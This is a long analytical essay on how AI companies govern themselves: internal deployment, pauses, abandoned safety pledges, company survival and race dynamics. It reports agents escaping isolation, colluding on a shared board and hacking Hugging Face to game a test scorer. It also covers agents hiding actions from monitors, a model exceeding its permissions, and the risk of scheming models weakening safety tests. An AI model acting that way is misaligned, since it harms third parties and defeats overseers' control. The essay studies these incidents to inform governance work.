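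### Internal deployment

If a company finishes a model in March and starts selling it in September, its staff can use it for six months to write code, plan strategy and design its successor, while customers and most officials may not know it exists. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect companies to deploy their most advanced systems internally first, and never to release some of them.

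An internal model may have fewer safeguards than a public one, and it may also have much wider access to the company's systems and do more valuable work. If it speeds up research, a company with a slight lead can use it to extend that lead, and may prefer to keep it secret rather than sell it.

This gives a few people a secret advantage, one of the conditions for an AI-enabled coup. Stix and colleagues warn that a company could gain enough power this way to disrupt democratic institutions. They also consider a scheming model, which secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. If the company used such a model for safety research, the model could help weaken the tests meant to catch it.

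One proposal is for companies to test a model for scheming before using it internally, and to restrict who can use it and for what. A new board would oversee these decisions, and a separate team would monitor the model's use. Companies would also tell selected staff and government agencies what the model can do, and prepare emergency plans with governments. These measures would probably work better against a scheming model than against a scheming chief executive, who might appoint the board and decide which officials hear about the model. An outside board member with direct access to the records would make it harder for the chief executive to evade oversight.

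Some rules on internal use do exist. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 legal texts from the United States and the European Union, including proposals, and found that the word "deploy" could usually cover internal use. Once a model reaches the High threshold for hacking, OpenAI's 2025 framework also requires protection against misaligned models before large-scale internal use.

But according to IT Home, OpenAI's employees can give internal models access to the internet, the company's code and its Slack messages, so the company relies heavily on monitoring. In October 2026, METR and the safety group Redwood Research reported a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier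 AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### Protecting the weights

The security of a model's weights could affect the risk of extinction, since a thief could ask the stolen model for help with a pathogen. If thieves had a 1% chance of success each month, they would have about a 30% chance of succeeding within three years.

Anthropic gave the security of its model weights as one reason for delaying its next model in November 2026. It is setting up new computing systems that should protect the weights better, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company has also fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its systems, La Nación reports in *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. A thief may need only one vulnerability, so that number is hard to interpret without knowing how many remain or how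 serious the fixed ones were.

A developer can also copy much of what a model can do without stealing its weights, by training another model on its answers. This is called *distillation*. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that the copy can acquire dangerous skills without the original's safeguards. The model's private reasoning is especially useful for distillation because it contains steps that the final answer omits. In an internal test, attackers recovered this reasoning in 54% of attempts on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra, which had newer safeguards. At that lower rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts without getting caught would still succeed about twice. A rival can also learn from the final answers, which customers have to see.

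### AI that does AI research

A company could also lose control if AI systems do most AI research, because new models could arrive faster than people can check them. One way a model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is to produce a generation of progress, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 (for example, four weeks), and keep this up for several months. At four weeks each, there would be 13 generations a year, compared with two or three at the 2024 speed. A safety team that needed six weeks to test each model would still be testing one when the next was ready.

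In November, Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research the next one. Dario Amodei has proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to La Nación. He compares the wait to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

The length of the wait makes a large difference. Suppose each generation takes four weeks of research, which can't start until the wait is over.

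| Wait after each model | Time per generation | Generations per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 days | 13 |
| 14 days | 42 days | About 9 |
| 60 days | 88 days | About 4 |
| 90 days | 118 days | About 3 |

The real effect would probably be smaller, because older models could continue the research during the wait. A wait is also useful only if people spend it testing the new model and someone has the authority to extend it. Fourteen days might be enough to notice that a model disables its monitors, but probably not to find out whether it hides its goals.

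### The values written into a model

Companies also decide how their models should behave. Anthropic describes this in a document it calls a constitution, and OpenAI in its Model Spec. Developers can train a model to follow such a document by rewarding answers that fit it and penalising those that don't.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Few people would object to any of these, but they often conflict. For example, if a user asks for help with a legal but cruel plan, a model may be unable to act with both faithfulness and care.

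The Model Spec therefore ranks instructions. Nobody using the model can override its "root" rules, but users can switch off "user"-level rules. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz found that OpenAI had moved a rule on controlling and communicating side effects from root to user level. If a user asks an agent to free up space on a shared computer, the rule should discourage it from deleting a colleague's files without warning, but the user can now tell the agent to ignore the rule. The change may have little practical effect, since users already had considerable control over side effects.

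OpenAI also removed passages telling its models to love humanity and be curious, which it classed as guidance on style. Mowshowitz disagreed, and thought the update widened the difference between OpenAI's approach and Anthropic's. OpenAI's document consists mainly of principles and rules, while Anthropic's puts more emphasis on character and virtue. Outsiders can check whether a model follows rules more easily than whether it has good character, but good character might do better in situations that no rule covers.

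These documents could contribute to lock-in if AI systems with the chosen values later ran important institutions or trained their own successors. A sentence a few employees wrote in 2026 might then affect people for a very long time. But the link is currently weak. OpenAI said its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. The company can also revise the document and train new models, so the values become hard to reverse only if later systems resist the change or nobody can make it.

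### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. It had reduced their safeguards to see their full ability and had tried to isolate them from other systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the agents got around these controls and broke into part of the company's research infrastructure, then into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. According to KTVU, they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.

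METR investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep separate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, adds that OpenAI had been training models with access to such a board for months and discovered this only after the attack.

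The attack took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion first and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI didn't trace it to its own agents until 20 July, about a week after the attack.

The attack is evidence that the early steps in a loss of control can happen, because the agents escaped, cooperated and attacked a target that their developer hadn't chosen. It is much weaker evidence that AI systems seek power, since these agents were trying to do well on a test. But an agent that breaks into other companies' systems for a better score could be dangerous even if it has no other goal.

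### What the companies stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed work at least five times between August and November 2026.

| When | Company | What it stopped | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models nearing release, and its largest planned run | Two weeks for the first; the second resumed on 28 August | To strengthen safeguards after Hugging Face |
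| August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the environments | To improve security and alignment |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A model had reached the internet |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI had a successor by 20 November | The model exceeded its authority in tests |
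| 30 November (announced) | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, and general release of new advanced models | At least six weeks for the pretraining | To meet a higher standard of safety |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI also moved resources to safety in August. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to the computing its models needed. The same computers could then do only about 83% as much other work. Because the monitoring continues after a pause ends, it could eventually displace more work than the pause did. Anthropic announced its own August measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a month after disclosing that Claude had hacked three organisations.

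OpenAI's September pause began after a model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Before restarting, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet through flaws that OpenAI hadn't known about. The company said it found no easy way for the agents to escape without its monitors detecting them. It fixed the flaws and resumed work on 1 October.

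The pause therefore led to a real improvement, but the same tests could have found these flaws before the model escaped. OpenAI has since cut off its frontier training environments from the live internet. It has also built a system called Control Room that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT Home. An agent could still send a password to someone outside the company within those 35 seconds.

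With GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI gave up a release instead of interrupting research. KTVU reports that the company's researchers had raised safety concerns. In tests, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. OpenAI lost whatever it would have earned from the model before a successor went on sale. By 20 November, 53 days after news of the decision, it was already describing the safeguards in GPT-6.2 Astra.

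The largest recent change is Anthropic's delay of its next frontier Claude model. The company moved the start of pretraining from November to January and reassigned more than 100 technical employees, many of them to work on alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Amodei called the delays costly but gave no figure. Anthropic's value had reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading, 19 November, and was about $1.3 trillion when Scripps News reported the delay. That fall doesn't measure the cost of the delay, because shares in AI companies had been falling generally.

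Outsiders can't estimate the costs of the other pauses much better. If a company's computers cost $10 million a day, leaving them idle for 11 days would waste $110 million. But the company might lose far less if engineers used them for safety tests or other projects.

### Why the companies stopped

Developers can clearly stop valuable work when they want to, even if a rival might benefit, but their reasons for stopping are much less clear. OpenAI's safety committee might have insisted on the company's pauses, or the executives might have decided alone. The executives might also have feared lawsuits, new laws or losing their researchers. Even an ordinary corporation with no charitable parent or public benefit purpose would have had good reasons to stop training agents that kept breaking into other people's computers.

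The pauses also mostly came after something had gone wrong. They show that companies can pause, but not that they would do so in time to prevent harm. This matters more for the far future than for ordinary accidents, because some catastrophes would leave nobody to learn from them.

Anthropic's November delay is the best candidate for an exception. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei said no incident had caused the delay and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He may well be right about his motives, but Claude's hacks had become public four months earlier, and OpenAI's agents had been in the news since July. Anthropic had also just raised $81 billion by selling shares, so it could afford to wait. The choice would be harder for a company that was short of money, was behind its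 rivals and had not yet suffered an incident.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice, and that outside forces sometimes leave it little choice.

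Zico Kolter's safety committee at OpenAI had asked for two delays before the July attack. Without knowing which models it wanted to delay, or whether the executives already planned to delay them, nobody can tell how much difference the committee made.

Internal documents could help to distinguish these explanations.

| Possible cause | Documents that would support it |
|---|---|
| A board or safety committee | Minutes or an order from before the executives agreed to stop, especially if they had wanted to continue |
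| The company's charter or legal purpose | A memo that considers the profitable option and rejects it because of the mission |
| Executives' concern about safety | A warning from safety staff, followed by a decision to stop before outsiders knew of the problem |
| Fear of outsiders | Legal advice, or messages from officials or customers, shortly before the decision |
| Technical or commercial convenience | Schedules showing that the model or the computers weren't ready anyway |

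The dates would be especially important. If OpenAI's executives decided to stop on a Monday and the committee approved this on Wednesday, its approval probably made little difference. But executives may stop because they expect the committee to object, in which case the minutes would record no disagreement. Earlier drafts and messages might reveal this, for example if an executive wrote that there was no point in asking Kolter's committee to approve the release.

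To find out whether a company would stop before an incident, researchers would need test results that crossed a threshold, a forecast of what a delay would cost, and the decision that followed. They would need these for models the company released as well as those it delayed. Companies usually announce when they stop, but have little reason to announce that they considered stopping and carried on.

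California's lawsuit against OpenAI may make some of these documents public. The state alleges that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro. The state could try to prove this with messages in which executives overruled safety staff, and OpenAI could respond with messages in which executives accepted a costly delay. The public may not see any of these messages if the case settles early or the court seals the evidence.

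## How long rules made by a company last

A company's rule can affect the far future in two ways. It can stay in force for a very long time, or it can decide the outcome of one event with lasting effects, even if the rule lapses soon afterwards. For example, a veto could prevent a deadly pandemic in 2031 and no longer exist by 2035.

### The survival of companies

Few companies last long enough for the first way to work. In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) studied more than 25,000 companies on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They measured a company's lifespan from when it first reported sales in a financial database to when it stopped. The typical half-life was about ten years in every industry. Age made little difference, so a company listed for 30 years was about as likely to disappear in the next year as one listed for ten.

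If half the companies disappear every ten years, a quarter remain after 20 years and (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in 1,000, after a century. This result depends heavily on the half-life. The estimates ranged from 7.0 to 11.9 years, mainly because the lowest left out companies that outlived the study.

| Half-life | Chance of lasting 50 years | Chance of lasting 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 years | 1 in 140 | 1 in 19,000 |
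| 10 years | 1 in 32 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 11.9 years | 1 in 18 | 1 in 330 |

These calculations become unreliable well beyond the 60 years of data. Daepp and colleagues point out that a constant death rate of 10% a year implies that no company should reach the age of 200, but several in Japan and Europe have. The Japanese builder Kongo Gumi was founded in 578 and went into liquidation in 2006. Death rates also change over time. *On the Mortality of Companies* finds that the survival of start-ups fell more steeply in data from 1947 to 1954 than in data from 1994 onwards.

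Mergers and acquisitions ended 45% of these companies, while bankruptcies and liquidations ended only 8%. A takeover can end a safety rule just as a bankruptcy can, because the buyer can usually replace the board and rewrite the charter. The engineers may then keep working, and the models may stay in use, without the rule.

### Being in force at the right moment

For the second way to work, the rule only has to be in force when the decisive event comes. Suppose a rule lasts L years on average, the event is W years away on average, and the chance of each stays the same from year to year. In any short period, the chances of the event and of the rule's lapse are in the ratio 1/W to 1/L. The chance that the event comes first is therefore

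(1/W) / (1/W + 1/L) = L / (L + W)

If the event is ten years away on average, the results are as follows.

| Average life of the rule | Chance that it is in force at the event |
|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 20% |
| 10 years | 50% |
| 50 years | 83% |
| 1,000 years | 99% |

Making the rule last 50 years instead of 2.5 adds 63 percentage points, and extending it from 50 years to 1,000 adds only 16 more. A company that wants to help people in the far future therefore doesn't need a rule that lasts for millennia. If AI is likely to become most dangerous within a few decades, the rule needs to last through those decades.

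The formula assumes, probably too optimistically, that the rule is no more likely to lapse just before the event than at any other time. A ban on releasing models that can help make a pathogen costs nothing until the company has such a model, and then it may cost billions of dollars. If managers tend to repeal rules that become expensive, even a rule that has lasted 20 years may be repealed just before it is needed.

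### Amoral drift

One reason to expect this is "amoral drift", the term the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used in 2017 for the tendency of listed companies to give up their social commitments over time.

Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 because it refuses to release a dangerous but lucrative model. A bidder who plans to release it offers $120 a share. A sole owner might refuse. But a shareholder with 100 of the company's billion shares knows that her choice won't affect the outcome, so she feels little responsibility and takes the extra $2,000. If most shareholders do the same, the bidder wins. Directors who foresee this may release the model themselves to keep their jobs. Hart and Zingales add that a company can drift towards profit even without a bidder, because many directors believe they have a legal duty to maximise shareholder value.

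OpenAI and Anthropic tried to prevent this by giving shareholders less power. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review* (2025), argues that shareholders are less of a threat than "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who own a stake in the company's future profits and who are essential to it.

A young AI company is often short of cash because it needs scarce researchers and enormous amounts of computing, and banks rarely lend to start-ups, so it pays partly in shares. An engineer who receives only a salary has some reason to prefer caution, because she could lose her job if the company fails and gains little if it triples in value. Owning shares gives her a reason to accept more risk. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to $80 billion in about a year, so $1 million of its shares would have become about $2.8 million. When a board puts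 the mission first, the staff can threaten to leave and the company's computing supplier can threaten to withdraw its computers. Sam Altman once said that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers.

This fits the crisis of November 2023, although the chapter's account of what drove the people involved is admittedly speculative. The chapter also describes private start-ups that are short of money. Anthropic has since listed its shares and has plenty of cash, so it could pay its engineers more in money and less in shares. The founders' votes and the Long-Term Benefit Trust also prevent the kind of hostile bid that Hart and Zingales described.

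One remedy the chapter considers is tying employees' shares to safety. For example, an engineer could receive 1,000 shares after three years if there has been no serious accident and 500 if there has. But someone has to measure safety, and a board that has already drifted could set easy targets. The chapter cites research showing that executives nearly always meet the environmental and social targets in their pay plans, and it favors an outside referee such as Anthropic's trust. Three years is also too short for a danger that may take 15 years to appear, and few engineers would wait 15 years for their shares.

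Alternatively, the company could borrow money on unusual terms and pay people in cash. With a "corporate social responsibility bond", it doesn't have to repay the lender if it meets its social goals. "FLY paper" (flexible low-yield paper) is a low-interest loan that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Suppose such a loan would turn into 10% of the company's shares if the company dropped a safety rule. The other owners would lose a tenth of their stake, giving them a reason to defend the rule. Lenders who will accept poor returns for the sake of safety are hard to find, and there may not be nearly enough of them to finance a company like Anthropic.

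### Pledges that companies changed

In 2018, after its employees protested against Project Maven, Google published a list of uses of AI that it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms. It removed the list in February 2025, less than seven years later. Two executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained the change by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies sharing democratic values should work with governments on national security. Managers had written the pledge and could delete it without a shareholder vote.

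Anthropic's promise to pause lasted 29 months. In its first safety framework, quoted by PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company said its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind. It dropped this in February 2026. Announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- Tests had produced unclear results. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.
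- Governments had done less than it hoped, and had turned their attention to competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to provide the safeguards that future models would need. A report by the research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen".

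Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a member of Anthropic's board contrasted the new flexible approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens but expected his judgement to fail when he did, so he had his sailors tie him up to stop him steering towards them. An AI company has a similar reason to bind itself if it expects that a powerful new model will be very hard to give up.

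Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. In Anthropic's defence, the policy was never presented as permanent, and GovAI notes that even the first version committed the company to updating it regularly. By July 2026 there had been nine versions, one every 18 weeks on average. But the right to make changes doesn't answer the critics' main concern, because a promise to pause is useful only if it still holds when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic said it was restructuring the policy before its models reached higher capability levels, which is when the promise would have mattered most.

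Both cases fit the theory of amoral drift, since each company dropped a promise as keeping it became more expensive. But neither company mentioned its employees' shares, and a developer that cared only about safety might also refuse to pause alone if it believed its rivals were reckless. Anthropic has given outsiders one way to tell these explanations apart by promising to follow its stricter recommendations for the industry if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. If they do and Anthropic still refuses, concern about rivals was probably not its real reason.

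Dropping a rule doesn't always change what a company does. Nine months after giving up its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed the training of its next model, though its framework doesn't guarantee that it will do so again.

Part of a rule can also outlast the company's commitment to it. Within months of Anthropic publishing the first safety framework, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones, and California's SB 53 now requires all three companies to keep publishing them. But the law leaves much of a framework's content to the company, so Anthropic could still delete its most demanding promise.

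Two abandoned pledges are little evidence of how often companies keep their promises, since a company that leaves its policy alone for another year doesn't make the news. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the voluntary commitments they had made to the White House. The average company earned about half of the available points, while OpenAI earned 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero. The researchers relied on public information, so a company could have had excellent security and scored zero because it never described it. Even so, outsiders couldn't tell whether most of these companies had kept that promise.

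### Companies owned by foundations

Hart and Zingales suggested that founders could protect a company's purpose with a board modelled on a charitable foundation's. Foundations own many companies in Denmark and a few well-known ones elsewhere, such as Bosch and Rolex. The founder gives the shares to the foundation permanently. Nobody owns the foundation, so no heir or investor can sell the shares and keep the money.

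*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 foundation-owned Danish companies with tens of thousands of others, using data from 2003 to 2012. It estimated that 30% of the foundation-owned companies survived past age 40, compared with 10% of the others.

This partly reflects which companies foundations own. A founder typically creates a foundation about 30 years after starting the company, so a company that fails after five years never has the chance to become foundation-owned. A fairer comparison includes only companies that reached the age of 30. Of these, 30% of the foundation-owned ones had disappeared by 60, compared with 80% of the others. If those rates continued, a 30-year-old company would have about a 30% chance of lasting another century under a foundation and about a 1 in 200 chance otherwise.

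The remaining gap may have other causes. Founders may choose foundations for companies that are already stable. The foundation-owned companies were also much larger, with 817 employees on average compared with 38. After accounting for size and profits, Thomsen and colleagues still found that foundation-owned companies were less likely than others to close or be taken over. But they found no significant difference from family-owned companies, so the benefit may come from having any patient owner.

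It is also unclear how much of this applies to AI. Danish foundation-owned companies borrow relatively little, and the study suggests that the arrangement suits companies that can fund much of their growth from their own profits. OpenAI has needed vast amounts of outside money. A typical Danish foundation also exists mainly to preserve its company, whereas a foundation with a safety mission may sometimes have to let its company fail. OpenAI's Foundation ought to do so if the company could survive only by releasing a model likely to cause a catastrophe.

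A foundation's directors also have to do their job. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), which reviews evidence from several countries, warns that good governance "cannot be taken for granted". According to research cited in *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, foundation-owned companies do best when the foundation's directors keep some distance from the managers but think of themselves as owners. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors lack that distance because they also sit on the company's board. Anthropic's trustees have more distance, but their terms were initially one year and two of the first five soon left, so they had little time to start thinking like owners.

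### Devices that bind later managers

A charter can require an unusually large majority, or *supermajority*, to change one of its clauses. In Delaware, lowering that threshold requires the same supermajority, so shareholders need 80% of the votes to lower an 80% threshold. Anyone with just over 20% of the votes can then block a change.

But a supermajority requirement doesn't always protect a rule. Directors may be able to merge the company into a new one with a different charter. A merger normally needs only a simple majority, unless the supermajority clause also covers mergers. Lawmakers can also change the default rules. Delaware once required two-thirds of the shares to approve a public benefit corporation's decision to give up that status, but it removed this requirement in 2020, so a simple majority is now enough unless the company's charter sets a higher threshold. Even a strict threshold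 offers little protection when a safety rule becomes so expensive that nearly every shareholder wants to repeal it.

A *purpose trust* gives the power to people outside the company. In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for particular people, such as the founder's children, who can sue if the trustees neglect their duties. A purpose trust serves an aim instead of particular people, so the trust's creator or a court names someone to enforce it.

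According to Anthropic's lawyers, the agreement behind the company's trust allows the company, or stockholders with a large enough stake held for long enough, to sue the trustees. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes this as odd, because the trust is meant to restrain the pursuit of profit. Shareholders might sue trustees who damaged the business, but would have little reason to sue trustees who allowed the release of a dangerous but profitable model. The trust could therefore fail if its trustees stopped objecting, even if the agreement stayed the same. A better arrangement would also let someone who gains nothing from Anthropic's profits sue the trustees.

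The *windfall clause*, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, is a promise by an AI company to give away a large share of its profits if they ever become enormous relative to the world economy. Suppose the world economy is worth $120 trillion a year, and a company promises half of any annual profit above 1% of that, or $1.2 trillion. If it made a profit of $3.2 trillion, it would owe $1 trillion. The promise would cost little to make now, since few companies expect to earn so much and nobody knows which companies would have to pay.

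The same feature makes the clause hard to enforce. By the time a payment was due, the company might be richer than most governments. It could move its profits to a company that had never signed, keep them below the threshold by spending more on computers, or press lawmakers to cancel the obligation. A binding contract with a charity would help, because the charity could sue for the money. But the charity might give up its claim to a large payment that might never come in exchange for a small one now. OpenAI's cap on investors' profits had a similar purpose, and it lasted only from 2019 to 2025.

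### When a permanent rule preserves a mistake

All of these devices would protect a bad rule as well as a good one. OpenAI's founding certificate of 2015 said that the company would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". At the time, many people saw openness as the best protection against a few companies controlling AI. If the certificate had left out "when applicable" and had been impossible to amend, OpenAI might have had to publish the weights of a model that could help someone make a pathogen.

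A legally protected purpose can also preserve an injustice. Stephen Girard, a Philadelphia banker who died in 1831, left a fortune for a school for poor white orphan boys. The school admitted its first Black students in 1968, after years of litigation. The racial restriction had lasted more than a century, partly because Girard's wishes had strong legal protection.

Rules about AI can become outdated much sooner. When Anthropic wrote its first framework in 2023, language models were essentially chatbots. Anthropic left the safeguards for much more capable models largely undefined because it couldn't tell what they should be. If it had written detailed rules and made them permanent, its staff might now be spending their time on tests that no longer measure the danger.

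Whether to make a rule hard to change depends on which error is likely to do more damage. Let m be the chance that the rule turns out to be a mistake, and t the chance that later managers would wrongly drop it if they could. Firmness is better when

t × (harm from dropping a good rule) > m × (harm from keeping a bad one)

A rule that no one person may retrain a model in secret seems very unlikely to become a serious mistake, so m might be 2%. A power-hungry chief executive would have an obvious reason to repeal it, so t might be 20%, and repeal could lead to a permanent seizure of power. Even if both errors were equally harmful, the company should make the rule very hard to change. By contrast, a rule that every model must pass a particular pathogen test written in 2026 will almost certainly become outdated, so m is close to 100%. Scientists should be able to replace the test without a shareholder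 vote.

A single policy can combine a permanent rule with a flexible one. For example, a charter could permanently require independent approval before the company releases a dangerous model, but let the approvers choose the tests. This would leave some risk, because approvers who wanted a release could choose an easy test.

Any rule can become a mistake, so there should probably be some way to amend even the firmest. According to the Reuters report on KSL, Anthropic's prospectus gives a similar reason for planning for the possible loss of its trust's special share, which is to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The danger is that the people who decide that circumstances have changed may be the ones who would profit from the amendment.

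A waiting period would make it harder for a company to drop a safety rule under competitive pressure. Managers could be allowed to tighten a rule immediately, but to weaken it only with a year's public notice and the consent of an independent group with no stake in the company's profits. They could still correct a mistake, but they couldn't drop the rule in the week that a rival released a better model. The delay would do harm if the rule itself turned out to be dangerous, for example by preventing engineers from installing an urgent security fix. The independent group could therefore have the power to suspend a rule for a few days in an emergency, after which it would automatically take effect again.

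## What competition and governments leave to the company

A company can write good rules, keep them for decades and still have little effect on the far future, because rivals or governments may determine the outcome. In 2021 Baum and Schuett argued that companies matter enough that people who study AI's long-term effects should give corporate governance as much attention as public policy.

### The 2021 argument

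Baum and Schuett applied three tests common in effective altruism. They asked whether the area was important, neglected, and tractable, meaning that work on it could achieve something.

To argue that corporate governance is important, they pointed out that companies ran 45 of the 72 AGI projects GCRI had found in 2020, including some of the largest, such as DeepMind and OpenAI. A single AI system that took over the world would therefore probably belong to a company, and the outcome might depend on that company's safety standards. If many systems shaped the future together, the values of the whole industry would matter instead.

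To gauge how neglected the topic was, they searched the Effective Altruism Forum for posts about AI. "Corporate governance" returned six results and "public policy" returned 45. Three of the six were about their own work, and another said only that corporate governance was outside its scope. They also found that Open Philanthropy, a large funder, had supported many projects on AI risk but none that focused on corporate governance.

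They suggested that progress could come from hiring people with experience of companies and regulators, adapting existing tools such as certification and whistleblowing to advanced AI, and working out which measures to prioritize.

The claim about importance has held up best, since companies still build the most capable models. But the count of projects was a rough measure, because a three-person start-up counted as much as DeepMind. The count also shows only that companies build AI, not that their governance affects what they build. If competition forced every company to release the same models, their charters would have no effect on those models.

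The claim about neglect is out of date. Two attorneys general have negotiated over OpenAI's structure, and a jury has heard a case about its mission. The comparison of six posts with 45 was weak evidence even in 2021, because someone can write about whistleblowers at an AI company without using the words "corporate governance". Baum and Schuett acknowledged that their search had missed at least one relevant post. The ranking of measures they asked for is still largely missing.

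Tractability is harder to judge. Outsiders have changed how companies govern themselves, most clearly when OpenAI agreed to keep its nonprofit in control. But Baum and Schuett mostly listed possible research, which doesn't show that the research would change a company's conduct. Companies can also undo a change after a few years, as Anthropic did when it abandoned its promise to pause.

### A model of a race

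In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster, so a level of 0.7 leaves a 30% chance of one. A disaster is equally bad for everyone.

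Suppose company A has a capability of 0.9 and company B has 0.6.

| A's safety | B's safety | A's score | B's score | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.4 | A | 80% |
| 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.4 | A | 55% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | B | 80% |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 0.25 | B | 65% |

A's lead is large enough that it can raise its safety from 0.2 to 0.45 and still win, which cuts the chance of disaster from 80% to 55%. If A insists on 0.7, B overtakes it and the chance returns to 80%, so A loses the lead without reducing the risk. But B might notice that A has slowed down and take the opportunity to be more careful too. If B chooses 0.35, the chance of disaster falls to 65% even though A has lost.

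A's caution can also make a disaster more likely. If B chose a safety level of 0.05, A could still win at 0.3, with a 70% chance of disaster. If A insisted on 0.7, B would win, and the chance would be 95%.

B's willingness to cut corners depends on what the model calls enmity, or e. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e. Suppose A chooses a safety level of s. To overtake A, B has to go just below s − 0.3, which is then its chance of a safe victory. If B lets A win, the result is worth s(1 − e) to B. B therefore overtakes if

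s − 0.3 > s(1 − e), or s > 0.3/e

If B thinks a victory for A would be as bad as a disaster, e is 1. A can't choose a safety level above 0.3 without losing, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If e is 0.5, A can choose 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. If e is 0.3 or less, A can choose complete safety and still win.

A company's governance can affect e, which measures how bad it is to lose the race to a rival, as well as the company's own level of safety. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a careful project with similar values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A windfall clause that shared enormous profits widely would also make losing the race less bad.

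Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that adding competing teams can make a disaster more likely, and so can giving teams better information about their rivals. A team that knows how far behind it is also knows which safety precautions it must skip to win. This is a reason not to publish detailed results on what a model can do, although outsiders need some of those results to judge the danger.

The effect of extra teams may matter to boards considering whether to dismiss a chief executive. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) argues that OpenAI's board may have made the company less safe by dismissing its chief executive in 2023. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, whom the article counts among OpenAI's most safety-oriented researchers, eventually left and started competing companies.

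### When one careful company helps

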